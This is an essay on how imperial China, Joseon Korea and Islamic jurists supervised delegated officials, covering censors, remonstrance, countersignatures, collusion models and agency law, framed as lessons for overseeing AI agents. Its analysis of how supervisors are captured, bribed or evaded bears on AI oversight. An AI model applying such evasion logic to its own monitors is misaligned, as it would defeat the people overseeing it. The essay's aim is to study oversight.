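# Historical non-Western institutions for supervising officials and their lessons for AI oversight

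## Delegated power and the problem of supervising it

Rulers of large states governed through officials they could not watch themselves, and many set up separate offices to supervise them. Imperial China and Joseon Korea had censors, who inspected other officials and accused them before the throne. Islamic rulers heard complaints against their own governors and appointed market inspectors, and Islamic jurists worked out in detail what an agent owes the person he acts for. Japanese offices circulated written proposals until everyone concerned had put a seal on them. These institutions differed greatly in purpose and effectiveness, but they all had to deal with the fact that people who delegate power usually learn how it is used from those who now hold it.

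Emperor Xuanzong of the Tang dynasty, who ruled China from 712 to 756, had this problem for years. In 751 one of his armies attacked the kingdom of Nanzhao, in the south-west, and lost some 60,000 men. Yang Guozhong, a cousin of the emperor's favourite consort and a friend of Xianyu Zhongtong, the governor who led the army, reported the defeat to the emperor as a great victory. The next year Yang became chancellor. When a flood did heavy damage in 754, he denied it and had two officials demoted for reporting it, so anyone else who reported the damage could expect the same. Xuanzong could dismiss or execute any of these men, but he had no reliable source of news that Yang could not punish.

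Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A *principal* is a person or body that delegates power, such as an emperor, a caliph or a firm. An *agent* acts on the principal's behalf with some freedom of judgment. The agent knows things about the work and his own conduct that the principal does not, which is called an *information asymmetry*. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) names a 1976 article on the firm by Michael Jensen and William Meckling as the classic paper of the theory. It also describes a much older body of common law, which treats agency as a relationship of trust in which the agent agrees to work under the principal's control. The economic theory makes fewer assumptions about the relationship and studies what an agent with his own interests will do.

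In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, and argue that real authority depends on who has the information. Xuanzong held formal authority, but Yang had a good part of the real authority. Their theory also explains why a ruler cannot simply take back all the authority he has delegated. Giving an agent more real authority increases the agent's initiative but reduces the principal's control. If a governor had to ask the capital before opening a granary, he might steal less, but people would starve while he waited for an answer.

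An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser. It raises the same questions, and some writers have compared it to an official, because the person who sets it to work cannot follow everything it does. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that this person can monitor the agent only if its design lets a human observe and understand its actions.

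### More reports, or a third party

A principal who distrusts the reports can demand more of them, as the Qianlong emperor of the Qing dynasty did in 1740. Provincial officials already sent the Board of Revenue accounts of their public grain stores after the end of each year, but the emperor complained that local magistrates still treated the granaries as a minor matter. From 1741 he had every provincial governor write directly to him each winter to report the stocks actually in store. According to *Nourish the People*, a history of these granaries, county offices compiled the figures, the provincial treasurer checked and combined them, and the governor sent up the summary. The emperor got his numbers sooner, but they still came from the magistrates he had complained about.

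Personal letters also failed to end dishonesty elsewhere in the Qianlong emperor's government. In *乾隆朝官員貪腐原因新探*, a study of a famine-relief fraud in Gansu province, Li Chong (李翀) argues that the emperor wanted more personal control than he could exercise, and that officials obeyed outwardly while doing as they liked.

The other course is to bring in a *supervisor*, a third party who watches agents and either reports on them or stops them. In China this was the Censorate, the central agency that inspected officials and brought charges against them. But a supervisor is also an agent, with a career to look after. *Capture* occurs when a supervisor serves those it should watch, or a faction, instead of its purpose. Yang Guozhong himself had been a censor. In 747 the chancellor, Li Linfu, used Yang and two other men to bring false charges against people connected with the crown prince, whom Li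 wanted to undermine. The accusations destroyed several hundred households, yet anyone judging Yang by the number of cases would have thought him a very active censor.

### Patrols and alarms

A supervisor can go and look, or wait for somebody to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named these methods "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. They were writing about the United States Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still teaches the distinction to members and their staff. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do on its own initiative, hoping to find violations and to discourage them by being seen to look. The yearly budget hearings are an example. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine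 decisions, accuse an agency and seek a remedy. The manual's example is from 2014, when news media and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients who had been waiting, and Congress then investigated and passed a law. This is not a pure fire alarm case, because an inspector general is a paid supervisor who looks for problems.

Patrols are expensive and reach only a sample. Alarms cost the principal little, and they work where no inspector goes, because the people harmed by the abuse are already there. The prospect of a complaint may also restrain an official before anyone makes one. But alarms depend on a victim who knows about the abuse, can reach someone with power over the official, and dares to try. Wang Jin, a student from Hunan, lost his status over notes smuggled into an examination. He said he had been framed and took his case to Beijing.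 Academia Sinica's *False Accusation of Dismissed Student Wang Jin at an Examination Official*, a catalogue entry for a document of 1787, reports that investigators found he had smuggled the notes, that his appeal failed, and that the authorities banished him to an outlying military post. Such penalties discourage malicious complaints, but also truthful ones from people who doubt they can prove their case. Some abuses, such as falsifying a grain balance, also produce no complaint for years because they hurt nobody until the harvest fails.

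Scholars disagree about how much control the two methods give a principal. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two groups. One assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication. The other sees a great deal of oversight and assumes that it is enough. Both groups assume what they should demonstrate. Much depends on details such as how hard it is for a complainant to sound the alarm.

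### What an abuse costs

In a simple model, a supervisor deters abuse when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose an official can gain G from an abuse, say 100 ounces of silver from selling public grain. A supervisor catches him with probability p. If the supervisor reports him, he loses L, the money value of the fine, the lost office and anything worse. Assume he keeps the silver either way and cares only about the average result. The abuse then pays whenever G is greater than p times L. If the supervisor catches one theft in five and L is 400, the expected loss is 80 and the official steals. The ruler can raise p by hiring more inspectors or raise L by punishing more harshly. Raising L to 600 brings the expected loss to 120, and stealing no longer pays. Harsh sentences cost less than inspectors, which may be one reason rulers favored them.

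A supervisor willing to take bribes can either report an official he catches, which costs the official 600, or keep quiet for a fee. The official will pay up to 600. If the supervisor earns nothing extra by honesty and risks nothing by dishonesty, any fee is better than none, and the two might settle halfway, at 300. Since the official is caught one time in five, the expected cost of a theft falls to 60.

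| Loss if reported (L) | Expected cost with an honest supervisor | Bribe, at half of L | Expected cost with a bribed supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| 600 | 120 | 300 | 60 |
| 900 | 180 | 450 | 90 |

With 100 to gain, the official steals in every row of the last column. Raising L from 600 to 900 increases the supervisor's income by half and prevents no theft. If L went above 1,000 and the two still split the difference, the bribe would exceed 500 and deter theft by itself. But a supervisor who lives off bribes wants the theft to continue, so if he deals with the same officials year after year, he will keep his price a little under 500. The heavier penalty also lets him extort honest officials, who will pay to have a false charge dropped.

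Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, developed a theory of such coalitions and concluded that they can considerably reduce both communication within a hierarchy and the effort supervisors make. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish between agreeing after an inspection to misreport the result and paying the supervisor beforehand not to look. The table describes the first type. If the official pays in advance, p falls to zero, so the size of L no longer matters, and there is no concealed finding for anyone to uncover later.

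By 755 Emperor Xuanzong's ministers were warning him that An Lushan, a general with three frontier commands, meant to rebel. Xuanzong had an edict drafted to split up the commands, but he set it aside and sent a eunuch, Fu Qiulin, to take the general fresh fruit and observe him. An Lushan bribed Fu, who reported well of him. Xuanzong eventually found out and had Fu killed, but An Lushan rebelled that winter and took the eastern capital within weeks. The risk of death did not deter Fu from taking the bribe, presumably because he thought nobody would find out.

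### Who supervises the supervisor

The natural remedy is to make taking the bribe risky for the supervisor. Suppose L is still 600, and a second inspector exposes three cover-ups in ten, each time costing the supervisor 1,500. The supervisor now expects to lose 450 on average, so he wants a bribe of more than that. The official would still lose his 600 in three cases out of ten after paying, so he will offer at most 420, and they cannot agree on a price. This remedy requires no change in the official's punishment, but it works only if the second inspector is honest.

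The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007). He recalled that the Roman satirist Juvenal asked the question about the guards a husband sets over his wife, while a speaker in Plato's *Republic* thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If every guardian does need one, the series never ends, and even if each can watch several others, the capacity for guarding may run out. Hurwicz nevertheless thought that in practice things were "not so bad". Some rules need no guardian, as when a device in a car park slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he called "intervenors" and thought perhaps rare, have standards that rule out corruption and enough power or prestige to restrain the guardians below them. Where there are no intervenors, elections can help. He also noted the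 work of Elinor Ostrom and others on groups whose members enforce the rules on one another.

Emperors and caliphs could not rely on an electorate to check their officials, but they had other methods. They looked for men of strict character, set offices to watch each other, and required *countersignatures*, so that an order or appointment took effect only after a second office approved it. A countersignature rule comes fairly close to enforcing itself, as long as clerks refuse to act on a paper without the second seal. Mutual enforcement is the hardest of these methods to judge. From 1786, according to *Nourish the People*, Qing prefects were supposed to check the county granaries for deficits and pass the monthly accounts upward with their own guarantee. The guarantee gave a prefect a reason to look for deficits, but once he had signed, it also gave him a reason to hide any he had missed.

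### Five questions for any supervisor

The first question about a supervisory body is who appoints and pays it. A censor whose promotion depends on the chancellor will hesitate to accuse him, and one who cannot live on his salary will accept even a small bribe to stay silent.

A supervisor has a *direct channel* if it has the right to report to the principal without going through the officials it reports on. Governors sent their grain letters straight to the Qianlong emperor, but they were reporting on their own provinces, so he got only part of the benefit of a direct channel.

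A third question is how much evidence a supervisor needs before accusing an official. Supervisors who must prove every charge will leave many suspicions unreported. If they may accuse on rumour, they can act early, but they can also ruin innocent people on behalf of a faction, as Yang did.

It also matters whether a supervisor can stop an act or only report it. A supervisor who can only report an empty granary does so after the grain is gone. The power to veto lets the supervisor prevent the loss, but it also delays honest business and creates daily opportunities to take bribes.

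The last question is what happens to a supervisor who is wrong, and to one who is merely unwelcome. The officials who accurately reported the flood of 754 lost rank for it, while Fu Qiulin's false report was welcome for months. A ruler who lets people suffer for accurate bad news will get less of it, whatever formal rights he has given them.

### Judging success from the records

These questions are easier to answer for an institution that no longer exists than whether it worked. No emperor randomly assigned censors to some provinces and not others, as economists have since done with auditors. The number of accusations is a poor measure of success, because a low number may reflect honest officials or frightened censors, and a high number may reflect vigilant censors or a purge.

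The written record is itself biased, because men of the supervisors' own class wrote most of it, especially in China. Xu Kaixiang's (許凱翔) *《隋書》、《晉書》〈五行志〉的天人觀念* examines how Tang officials chose which floods and droughts to include in their histories of earlier dynasties. They worked from a doctrine that heaven answers bad government with disasters, so recording a flood also meant judging a ruler. Wei Zheng, who finalized the text of the annals and biographies in the *Book of Sui* and wrote their prefaces and closing comments, was famous for telling his own emperor that he was wrong. Such authors were likely to be generous to officials who spoke up and hard on rulers who ignored them. The story of Yang Guozhong needs the same caution. Soldiers murdered him in 756, and the scholar-officials who later compiled the histories had a strong motive to blame the disaster on him.

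The most useful evidence is therefore what the writers had little reason to invent, such as a censor's complaint about other censors, or signs that officials went to trouble and expense to avoid an inspection. Agreement between documents from different offices also helps, though even plain numbers need careful interpretation. In 1778 an inspection found the granaries of Fengtian, in Manchuria, full to their target of about 1.2 million *shi*, a measure of volume. The grain figures reported for that year seem to total only 591,866 *shi*. *Nourish the People* concludes that part of the grain was hulled millet, which has to count double to be comparable with the rest, and that officials at the Board of Revenue in Beijing probably added the two kinds together without converting. The corrected total is 1,103,242 *shi*, so the low figure probably reflects an accounting error in Beijing rather than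 theft by the granary keepers.

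## Inspectors and remonstrators in China, 221 BC to 1279

The First Emperor of Qin, who united China in 221 BC, divided it into thirty-six districts called commanderies and put an imperial inspector in each, alongside the civil and military heads. The inspectors did little to help his son, the Second Emperor, who came to the throne in 210 BC. He relied on Zhao Gao, a eunuch who persuaded him to stay inside the palace and let Zhao deal with the ministers. Sima Qian, who tells the story in the *Records of the Grand Historian*, wrote about a century later under the dynasty that had replaced the Qin, so some of the scenes may be legend.

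The emperor was partly to blame, because he had a messenger punished for returning from the east with news of a rebellion. The next messengers told him there were only a few bandits, nearly all of them already caught, and this pleased him. Zhao then ruined the emperor's means of checking what he was told. In 208 BC he accused the chancellor, Li Si, of treason and sent some of his own followers to the prison posing as censors and other imperial officers. Each time Li told them the truth, they had him beaten. When the emperor sent a real investigator, Li took him for another impostor and confessed.

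In 207 BC Zhao, by then chancellor, brought a deer to court and presented it to the emperor as a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and others said it was a deer. Language Log's *Pointing at a deer and calling it a horse* reprints Burton Watson's translation, in which Zhao had the truthful officials executed at once. The Chinese text is vaguer, and may mean only that he secretly brought charges against them.

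Everybody could see that the animal was a deer, so nobody could claim to have made an honest mistake. Zhao learned who would contradict him in front of the emperor, and the survivors learned that their colleagues would not support them. From then on, the emperor could learn nothing from agreement at court. If one province in five is in revolt and every official always reports peace, a ruler who hears that a province is peaceful should still put the chance of revolt at one in five. Sima Qian gives a second version in which all the courtiers say "horse", and the emperor concludes that his own mind is failing and sends for a diviner.

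Later that year Zhao's son-in-law led soldiers into the palace to force the emperor to kill himself. The emperor asked the one eunuch who had stayed with him why he had not spoken up earlier. The eunuch answered that if he had, he would not have lived this long. "Pointing at a deer and calling it a horse" is still a Chinese phrase for a deliberate falsehood. Hong Kong protesters have used it against the police, and some writers on AI have used the story.

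### Low-ranking inspectors under the Han

The Han dynasty, which ruled with one interruption from 202 BC to AD 220, at first supervised its commanderies by sending out clerks from the chancellor's ministry at irregular intervals, according to *The local administration* (Bielenstein, 1980). In 106 BC the government grouped the commanderies outside the capital region into thirteen provinces and appointed an inspector for each.

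Han ranks were named after nominal salaries in *shi* of grain. The grand administrator who ran a commandery ranked at 2,000 *shi*, and the inspector who watched him ranked at 600. De Crespigny (1966), in *The Recruitment System of the Imperial Bureaucracy of Later Han*, notes that some heads of prefectures, the next level down from commanderies, also outranked the inspector. The inspector could not give any of these men orders, but he could report their misconduct directly to the capital.

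A handbook by Cai Zhi, a scholar of the second century AD, preserves the six matters that an inspector might examine:

1. Powerful families who held more land and housing than the law allowed and bullied their weaker neighbours.
2. Administrators who ignored edicts and enriched themselves at the people's expense.
3. Administrators who handled doubtful criminal cases carelessly, and punished or rewarded people according to their mood.
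4. Administrators who appointed their favourites and kept out better men.
5. Administrators' sons and brothers who used the family's position to ask for favours.
6. Administrators who sided with local magnates and took bribes.

The inspector was to ignore everything else. At the census of AD 2, the empire had 103 commanderies and kingdoms and 1,314 prefectures, so an average province had about eight commanderies or kingdoms and a hundred prefectures. An inspector could get to know eight administrators, but hardly a hundred prefects and all their staff.

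Zhu Bo, an inspector in the later first century BC, once found several hundred petitioners blocking his road. He stopped his carriage and told those with complaints against junior county officers to take them to the commandery, because inspectors did not examine officers of that rank. He said those who wanted to accuse senior officials could come to his headquarters after his tour. The crowd soon dispersed. Zhu later discovered that an old clerk on his staff had gathered the crowd to test him, and he had the clerk killed.

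Inspectors toured in the autumn, reviewed prisoners and graded the administrators. In the Former Han, before AD 9, they reported in person at the capital at the end of each year. In the Later Han, which began in AD 25, they sent their reports with the clerk who carried the annual accounts.

Han officials disagreed about the inspectors' low rank. In 8 BC the chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, and a colleague complained that it was improper for juniors to judge their seniors, and the court replaced the inspectors with governors ranked at 2,000 *shi*. Three years later Zhu Bo, by then one of the highest ministers, got the decision reversed. He argued that inspectors worked hard because they could normally expect to govern a commandery after nine years, or sooner if they were outstanding. A governor of average ability who was already near the top, he said, would only protect his position. The seventeenth-century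 scholar Gu Yanwu also admired the use of low-ranking inspectors, because it let junior officials restrain senior ones.

*An Outline of the Local Administration of the Later Han Empire*, by de Crespigny, gives a less favorable account, in which administrators could dispute an inspector's authority and often defied it. An inspector had low rank but good prospects of promotion, so he had a motive to accuse people but no power to make them obey. He also had a reason to be tactful, since the post he hoped for would make him a colleague of the men he was inspecting.

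No inspector of an ordinary province could reach the most powerful people at court. In AD 142 Emperor Shun sent a special commission of eight to examine the provinces. Its youngest member, Zhang Gang, buried the wheels of his carriage just outside the palace district and refused to go further. He asked why he should bother about foxes when wolves were blocking the road. He accused Liang Ji, the commander-in-chief and brother of the empress. The emperor thought Zhang was right but did nothing. *The Administrative Structure of Later Han*, in A Biographical Dictionary of Later Han to the Three Kingdoms, judges that the commission had only limited success.

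### From inspectors to governors

The provincial supervisors acquired more power in stages, usually for sensible reasons. Originally, when the head of a province accused an administrator, the three highest ministers sent their own people to verify the charge before anyone lost his post. Emperor Guangwu, who founded the Later Han, dropped this step because he distrusted the ministers. Around AD 30, an official named Zhu Fu protested that the provincial heads got their information from assistants ranked at 100 *shi*, who were now in effect deciding whether great officials kept their posts. The assistants were also local recruits, according to the Biographical Dictionary, so they would have had friends and enemies in the places they reported on.

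Guangwu restored the low-ranking inspectors in AD 42. In normal times they could still only report, but when banditry was too much for a single commandery to handle, an inspector could raise troops throughout his province and command them. In the far south, where messages took too long, the inspector of Jiaozhi could act on his own initiative. Starting in the early second century, even censors from the capital sometimes led armies.

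After the Yellow Turban revolt of 184, rebellions continued in many provinces. In 188 Liu Yan, one of the nine ministers, argued that inspectors had too little authority to suppress the rebellions, and proposed governors of ministerial rank. The court appointed three, including Liu, who became governor of Yi province in the south-west. He allowed a religious rebel to cut the mountain road to the capital, then reported that bandits had made communication impossible. When he died in 194, his son inherited the province. By then governors and other commanders were fighting each other across the country, and the dynasty, which formally ended in 220, survived in name only.

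In de Crespigny's account of the last stage, inspectors lost prestige as the central government weakened, and the court created governors because the inspectors were failing. Uematsu Shingo (植松慎悟, 2008) gives evidence of growth over the longer term. Warlords in the civil war before the Later Han based themselves on commanderies, while those at its end based themselves on provinces, which he attributes to the development of provincial administration in between. The two accounts are compatible. Inspectors' staffs and military duties had already made the province a workable unit of government by 188, when the court gave three provinces to governors who had no superior in the region and no inspector watching them.

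The supervisor of the capital province had always ranked higher than those of other provinces, and he could investigate anyone there, including the emperor's relatives. Between 91 and 45 BC he could also judge criminal cases and carry out the sentences himself. The court revived that authority in 189 AD for Yuan Shao, an ambitious nobleman, and within weeks his soldiers had killed about two thousand palace eunuchs.

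### The three branches of the Tang Censorate

The Tang dynasty (618–907) organised the Censorate in three branches. Attendant censors brought charges against officials and helped to try important cases. Palace censors policed behaviour at audiences and ceremonies. Investigating censors checked the ministries and toured the provinces. Only ten investigating censors, later fifteen, covered more than three hundred prefectures. They held the second-lowest of the nine ranks, but they could *impeach* even a chancellor, which meant sending the ruler a formal accusation for decision.

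In 704 the censor Xiao Zhizhong accused the chancellor Su Weidao of corruption, and Su lost his position. The head of the Censorate scolded his censors for impeaching people without consulting him. Xiao replied that by tradition the Censorate had no chief, and that each censor served the ruler directly and could act alone. If censors needed the head's permission to impeach someone, he asked, whose permission would they need to impeach the head?

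According to Onogi, in *The Transformation of the Attendant Censor for Miscellaneous Affairs*, this independence had an institutional basis, because the power to discipline censors belonged to the longest-serving attendant censor, not to the head or his two deputies. Since the position went by seniority, nobody could fill it with someone chosen for his loyalty. One holder, Yang Shenjin, raised the standing of the post under Emperor Xuanzong, and punishing a censor became an elaborate ceremony in front of the censor's colleagues.

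The greater prestige made the post worth controlling. In the second half of the dynasty, the heads of the Censorate recommended who would be senior censor. He also held a post in the ministries, so the man who disciplined the censors belonged to the administration they inspected. Onogi concludes that the censors lost their autonomy as a result. In the tenth century the rulers of the Later Jin, one of the short dynasties after the Tang, blamed disorder at court on the Censorate and went back to choosing the senior censor by seniority, but they gave this up within a few years.

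The handling of complaints deteriorated too. Du You, who finished an encyclopedia of government in 801, recorded the older practice. People brought written complaints to the Censorate gate, where a censor came out to collect them. If he thought a case worth pursuing, he left out the complainant's name and wrote that he had "heard on the wind" of the abuse. This protected people who informed on powerful officials. But no particular censor was responsible for collecting the complaints, so petitioners waited while censors left the work to one another. In 726 the Censorate put one man on duty each day and began naming the complainant in the charge. These changes presumably shortened the queue, partly because some people became too afraid to complain. Du You thought that naming complainants defeated the purpose of the old rule.

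### Telling the emperor he is wrong

Censors mainly watched officials, while the Tang had separate posts for *remonstrance*, which is open criticism of the ruler's conduct or policy by an official whose duty is to give it. In 685 it added two grades, "reminder" and "omissioner", for officials who pointed out what the emperor had overlooked. The poet Bai Juyi became a reminder in 808 and explained to the emperor why the post ranked so low. He wrote that people in high positions value their positions, so they go along with things and say nothing, but a reminder's job was not worth enough to make him afraid of losing it. This is close to Zhu Bo's argument about inspectors, though Zhu wanted them to be eager for promotion.

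The Chancellery could also object to an order before it took effect. Of the three central departments, the Secretariat drafted edicts, the Chancellery reviewed them and the Department of State Affairs carried them out. Four supervising secretaries in the Chancellery could write corrections on a draft and send it back. Li Fan, a supervising secretary in the early ninth century, wrote his objections on the yellow paper of the edict itself. When a clerk suggested that he attach a separate white sheet, Li answered that this would be a memorandum, not a correction of the edict. He became a chancellor in 809, partly because of his reputation for such objections.

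This was a true countersignature, with the usual weaknesses. In 629 Emperor Taizong complained that his reviewers had lately approved everything, and said that anyone could do the job if it only meant passing documents along. Other rulers preferred reviewers who did not object. In 687 the chancellor Liu Yizhi refused to recognise an order from Empress Wu because it had not gone through the two departments, and she forced him to kill himself. Under Emperor Zhongzong, who reigned from 705 to 710, the empress and princesses sold offices through orders that the emperor issued from the palace without review. Officials carried out these orders, which came in envelopes sealed at a slant. Several thousand people reportedly bought posts this way, for 300,000 coins each.

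Taizong, who reigned from 626 to 649, is the standard example of a ruler who listened to criticism. He took the throne by killing two of his brothers, one of whom had employed Wei Zheng as an adviser. Taizong made Wei a remonstrance official. Soon afterwards, the emperor wanted to conscript boys under eighteen if they were big enough. Wei refused several times to sign the order. When the emperor demanded an explanation, Wei listed the promises about taxes and labour that Taizong had broken since becoming emperor. Taizong withdrew the order and gave Wei a gold jar.

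Emperor Taizong did not always take Wei Zheng's criticism well. After one audience he told his wife that he would kill that country bumpkin some day. Empress Zhangsun changed into formal court dress and congratulated him, saying that only an enlightened ruler could have so honest a minister. When Wei died in 643, Taizong wrote the inscription for his tomb. Within months he had the stone pulled down, after two men Wei had recommended fell into disgrace and he learned that Wei had shown copies of his criticisms to a court historian. In 645 Taizong invaded Korea and failed. He said that Wei would have stopped him, and he had the stone put up again.

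So even the best case depended on one man's temper and his wife's ability to manage it. Wee, in *Chinese emperors needed critics, just as world leaders do today*, treats Taizong as an exception and says that most emperors ignored or punished such advisers, so many kept quiet. The quarrel over the copies also casts some doubt on the record. Wei wanted posterity to know what he had said and Taizong wanted to be remembered well, so both had reasons to dramatize their exchanges. The story of the broken tombstone is easier to believe because it flatters neither of them.

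### Keeping the councillors out of the Censorate

The Song dynasty (960–1279) tried to stop chief councillors, the heads of its government, from choosing their own supervisors. In the 1030s Emperor Renzong removed two censors whom a chief councillor had selected. If councillors appointed censors, he said, nobody would dare to mention a councillor's mistakes. Under an edict of 1044, nobody recommended by a serving councillor could serve in the Censorate or hold a remonstrance post. Councillors' relatives could not hold these posts either.

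Remonstrance officials now had their own bureau, and they spent more of their time on ministers. The Song scholar Hong Mai, quoted in Taiwan Today, says the censors' task was to investigate corruption and keep discipline. The remonstrance officials' duties overlapped heavily with this, since they were to raise administrative failings, incompetent officials "from ministers of state down", and mismanagement in any department.

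The historian Qian Mu (1895–1990) thought that the Song had made a serious mistake. In the Tang, he argued, remonstrance officials belonged to the chancellors' own departments and criticised the emperor. In the Song, the emperor chose them and the councillors could not, so they attacked the councillors instead, who then struggled to get anything done. On this view, the Song rules protected the supervisors from the councillors but made them dependent on the emperor, and left nobody with the job of restraining him. The poet and official Su Shi had defended the arrangement around 1070. He told Emperor Shenzong that censors were not all good men and not always right, but that they needed sharpness and authority to stop a treacherous minister before he became too strong. Su compared them to cats, which people keep to get rid of mice, and said that a lack of mice was no reason to keep a cat that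 did not catch them.

Song censors could still accuse officials on the basis of rumour. In 1067 the censor Jiang Zhiqi charged Ouyang Xiu, an assistant councillor, with incest with his daughter-in-law. Ouyang had helped Jiang get his post, despite the rules, and other officials despised Jiang as Ouyang's tool. Attacking his patron was a way to prove his independence. Emperor Shenzong demanded the source of the story. Peng Siyong, the head of the Censorate, refused to give it, arguing that rulers who traced and punished rumours would soon hear none. Shenzong decided that the charge was baseless and demoted both accusers.

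Accounts of the Song often say that a censor who submitted nothing in his first hundred days had to leave for a provincial post or, in other versions, pay a humiliating fine. The evidence for this is weaker than for the rules on appointments, because it comes from collections of anecdotes and the versions disagree about the penalty. A better-attested edict of 1017 set up six censors and six remonstrance officials with higher pay and no other duties. At least one of them had to raise some matter each month. After three years, those who had made useful submissions could expect promotion, and those who had contributed nothing would move to posts without real work.

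The best-known anecdote about the hundred days concerns a censor named Wang Ping. As his deadline approached he had still submitted nothing, and his colleagues assumed he was preparing something important. Then he impeached the palace kitchen because there was a hair in the emperor's food. The story may be a joke, but it illustrates a real incentive. A censor near his deadline can accuse a chief councillor and risk his career, stay silent and take the penalty, or submit a trivial complaint at no risk. A quota on submissions penalizes silence but doesn't make serious accusations any safer. The review in the edict of 1017 was better in principle, because somebody had to judge whether the submissions were useful. But the judges were the emperor or his ministers, and the most useful submissions would be about their own mistakes.

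### The trial of Su Shi

In 1070 Wang Anshi, the minister behind a large programme of economic reform, wanted to appoint his supporter Li Ding to the Censorate. Li had assured the court that farmers liked the new state loans. Three officials whose job was to draft appointments refused in turn to draft Li's, and all three lost their posts. By 1079 Wang had retired, the emperor was directing the reforms himself, and Li Ding was head of the Censorate.

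Su Shi, who opposed the reforms, took up a new post as prefect of Huzhou that year. In his customary letter of thanks, he wrote that the emperor knew him to be too old-fashioned to keep up with the newly promoted men. One censor called this contempt for the court. Another, Shu Dan, submitted printed volumes of Su's poems, and Li Ding demanded severe punishment. Officers arrested Su at Huzhou and took him to the Censorate's prison in the capital.

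The censors questioned Su for months about his poems. In one, village boys pick up a fine town accent because they spend more than half the year in town. Su admitted that he was mocking the loan scheme, which drew farmers away from their fields to borrow money and spend it. An emperor might have wanted such a report from a man who had governed the countryside, but the censors treated it as slander. A councillor also found treason in a poem about juniper roots that only a sleeping dragon underground could know, but Emperor Shenzong replied that Su was writing about junipers.

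The court of judicial review found that the offence carried two years of penal servitude, which recent amnesties had cancelled. The censors wanted a harsher sentence and objected, but a second judicial office supported the judges. Shenzong then banished Su, who had spent about four months in prison, to the small town of Huangzhou, with a nominal post and no authority to sign documents. The government also punished more than twenty of his friends and correspondents, fining many of them for receiving the poems without reporting them.

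Writers have usually treated the case as persecution. Charles Hartman, who studied the surviving documents, reads the sentence as normal Song legal practice, with separate offices for investigation and judgment. Both descriptions fit. Separate judges prevented a worse outcome, but the censors had already gathered the evidence, held the prisoner and obtained the confession, and by then even a correct verdict could do little to protect critics. The Censorate in 1079 was serving the emperor, its proper principal, and had not been taken over by a chief councillor. The emperor wanted his reforms to succeed and did not much want to hear that they were failing.

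Qin Gui, a councillor who dominated the government from 1138 until his death in 1155, took control of the Censorate and the remonstrance bureau. The rules about appointments were still in force, but he got round them by controlling the officials' rewards. The *History of Song*, which is hostile to him, counts twenty-eight assistant councillors who came and went in his years of sole power. Twelve of them had risen from senior posts in the Censorate or the remonstrance bureau, where they had impeached the people Qin wanted removed. Most lasted no more than a few months before he removed them too. Moqi Xie, who led the prosecution of the general Yue Fei in 1141, became an assistant councillor the next year.

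## Officials as agents and trustees in Islamic law and government

Chinese emperors controlled their officials mainly through appointments, promotions and punishments. Muslim jurists also drew on private law, in which anyone who handles another person's property has duties to the owner. According to a well-known report, the prophet Muhammad sent Ibn al-Lutbiyya to collect alms from a tribe. He handed over part of what he brought back and kept the rest, saying that people had given it to him as presents. Muhammad asked from the pulpit why he had not stayed in his parents' house to see whether anyone would bring him presents there. Jurists cited the story to argue that an official may not keep presents that people give him because of his office.

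### Appointing an agent

Jurists call the contract of agency *wakala* and the agent a *wakil*. They base it partly on the Quran's story of the sleepers in the cave, who woke and sent one of the group to town with a silver coin to buy food. The four main Sunni schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) all accept the contract but differ on its details.

A principal can delegate only what he has the legal capacity to do himself, so a man who has lost his reason cannot appoint an agent. The agent must understand the transaction. Itani writes in *What Are the Conditions for a Valid Agency (Wakala) in Islam?* that a child of about seven may qualify if he knows that buying means paying for something and can tell a slightly unfair price from a very unfair one. People can delegate buying, selling, renting and paying debts, but not prayer, fasting, swearing an oath or stealing.

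The task also has to be reasonably clear. Itani gives "Buy land or a house for me" as an instruction too vague to be valid, but naming the location and the price is enough. The schools disagree about a principal who says "you are my agent in all affairs". *The Notion of ‘Wakalah’ in Pre-Modern Islamic Jurisprudence* (Ahmad and Khan, 2022) reports that Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists consider this appointment void, because the agent could ruin the principal without going beyond his instructions. Hanafi and Maliki jurists accept it, but the leading Hanafi opinion does not let such an agent give away the principal's property, free his slaves, endow a charity or divorce his wife.

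A principal can usually dismiss his agent at any time, unless someone else's rights depend on the agency, as when a creditor is relying on the agent to sell pledged goods. Death also ends the agency. But an agent in another city might keep trading for weeks before hearing of his dismissal. Hanafi jurists held that his acts bound the principal until the news reached him, which protected people who had dealt with him in good faith. The main Shafi'i view was that his authority ended at once, which protected the principal.

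### The agent who paid too much

An agent holds the principal's property in trust. If robbers take it on a road that sensible people use, the principal bears the loss. The agent has to pay only if he disobeyed his instructions, misused the property or was careless with it.

Suppose a merchant gives an agent 100 dinars to buy a certain horse for no more than that. If the agent buys it for 90, the merchant gets the horse and the remaining 10 dinars. If the horse dies of a sudden illness on the way home, the merchant bears the loss, but if it runs off because the agent forgot to tie it up, the agent owes the merchant its value.

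Now suppose the agent pays 120. Hanafi jurists treat the horse as his own purchase, so he owes the seller 120, must return the merchant's 100, and bears the loss if the horse dies. Later Hanbali handbooks give the horse to the merchant and make the agent pay the extra 20. The difference matters most when the horse is a bargain. If it is worth 150, the Hanafi agent gains 30 by disobeying, while the Hanbali agent loses 20. Sohail Zubairi, a Dubai adviser writing in Islamic Finance News, gives a version in which an unauthorised purchase binds the principal if it benefits him but falls on the agent if it harms the principal. That rule would remove the Hanafi agent's temptation, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a benefit.

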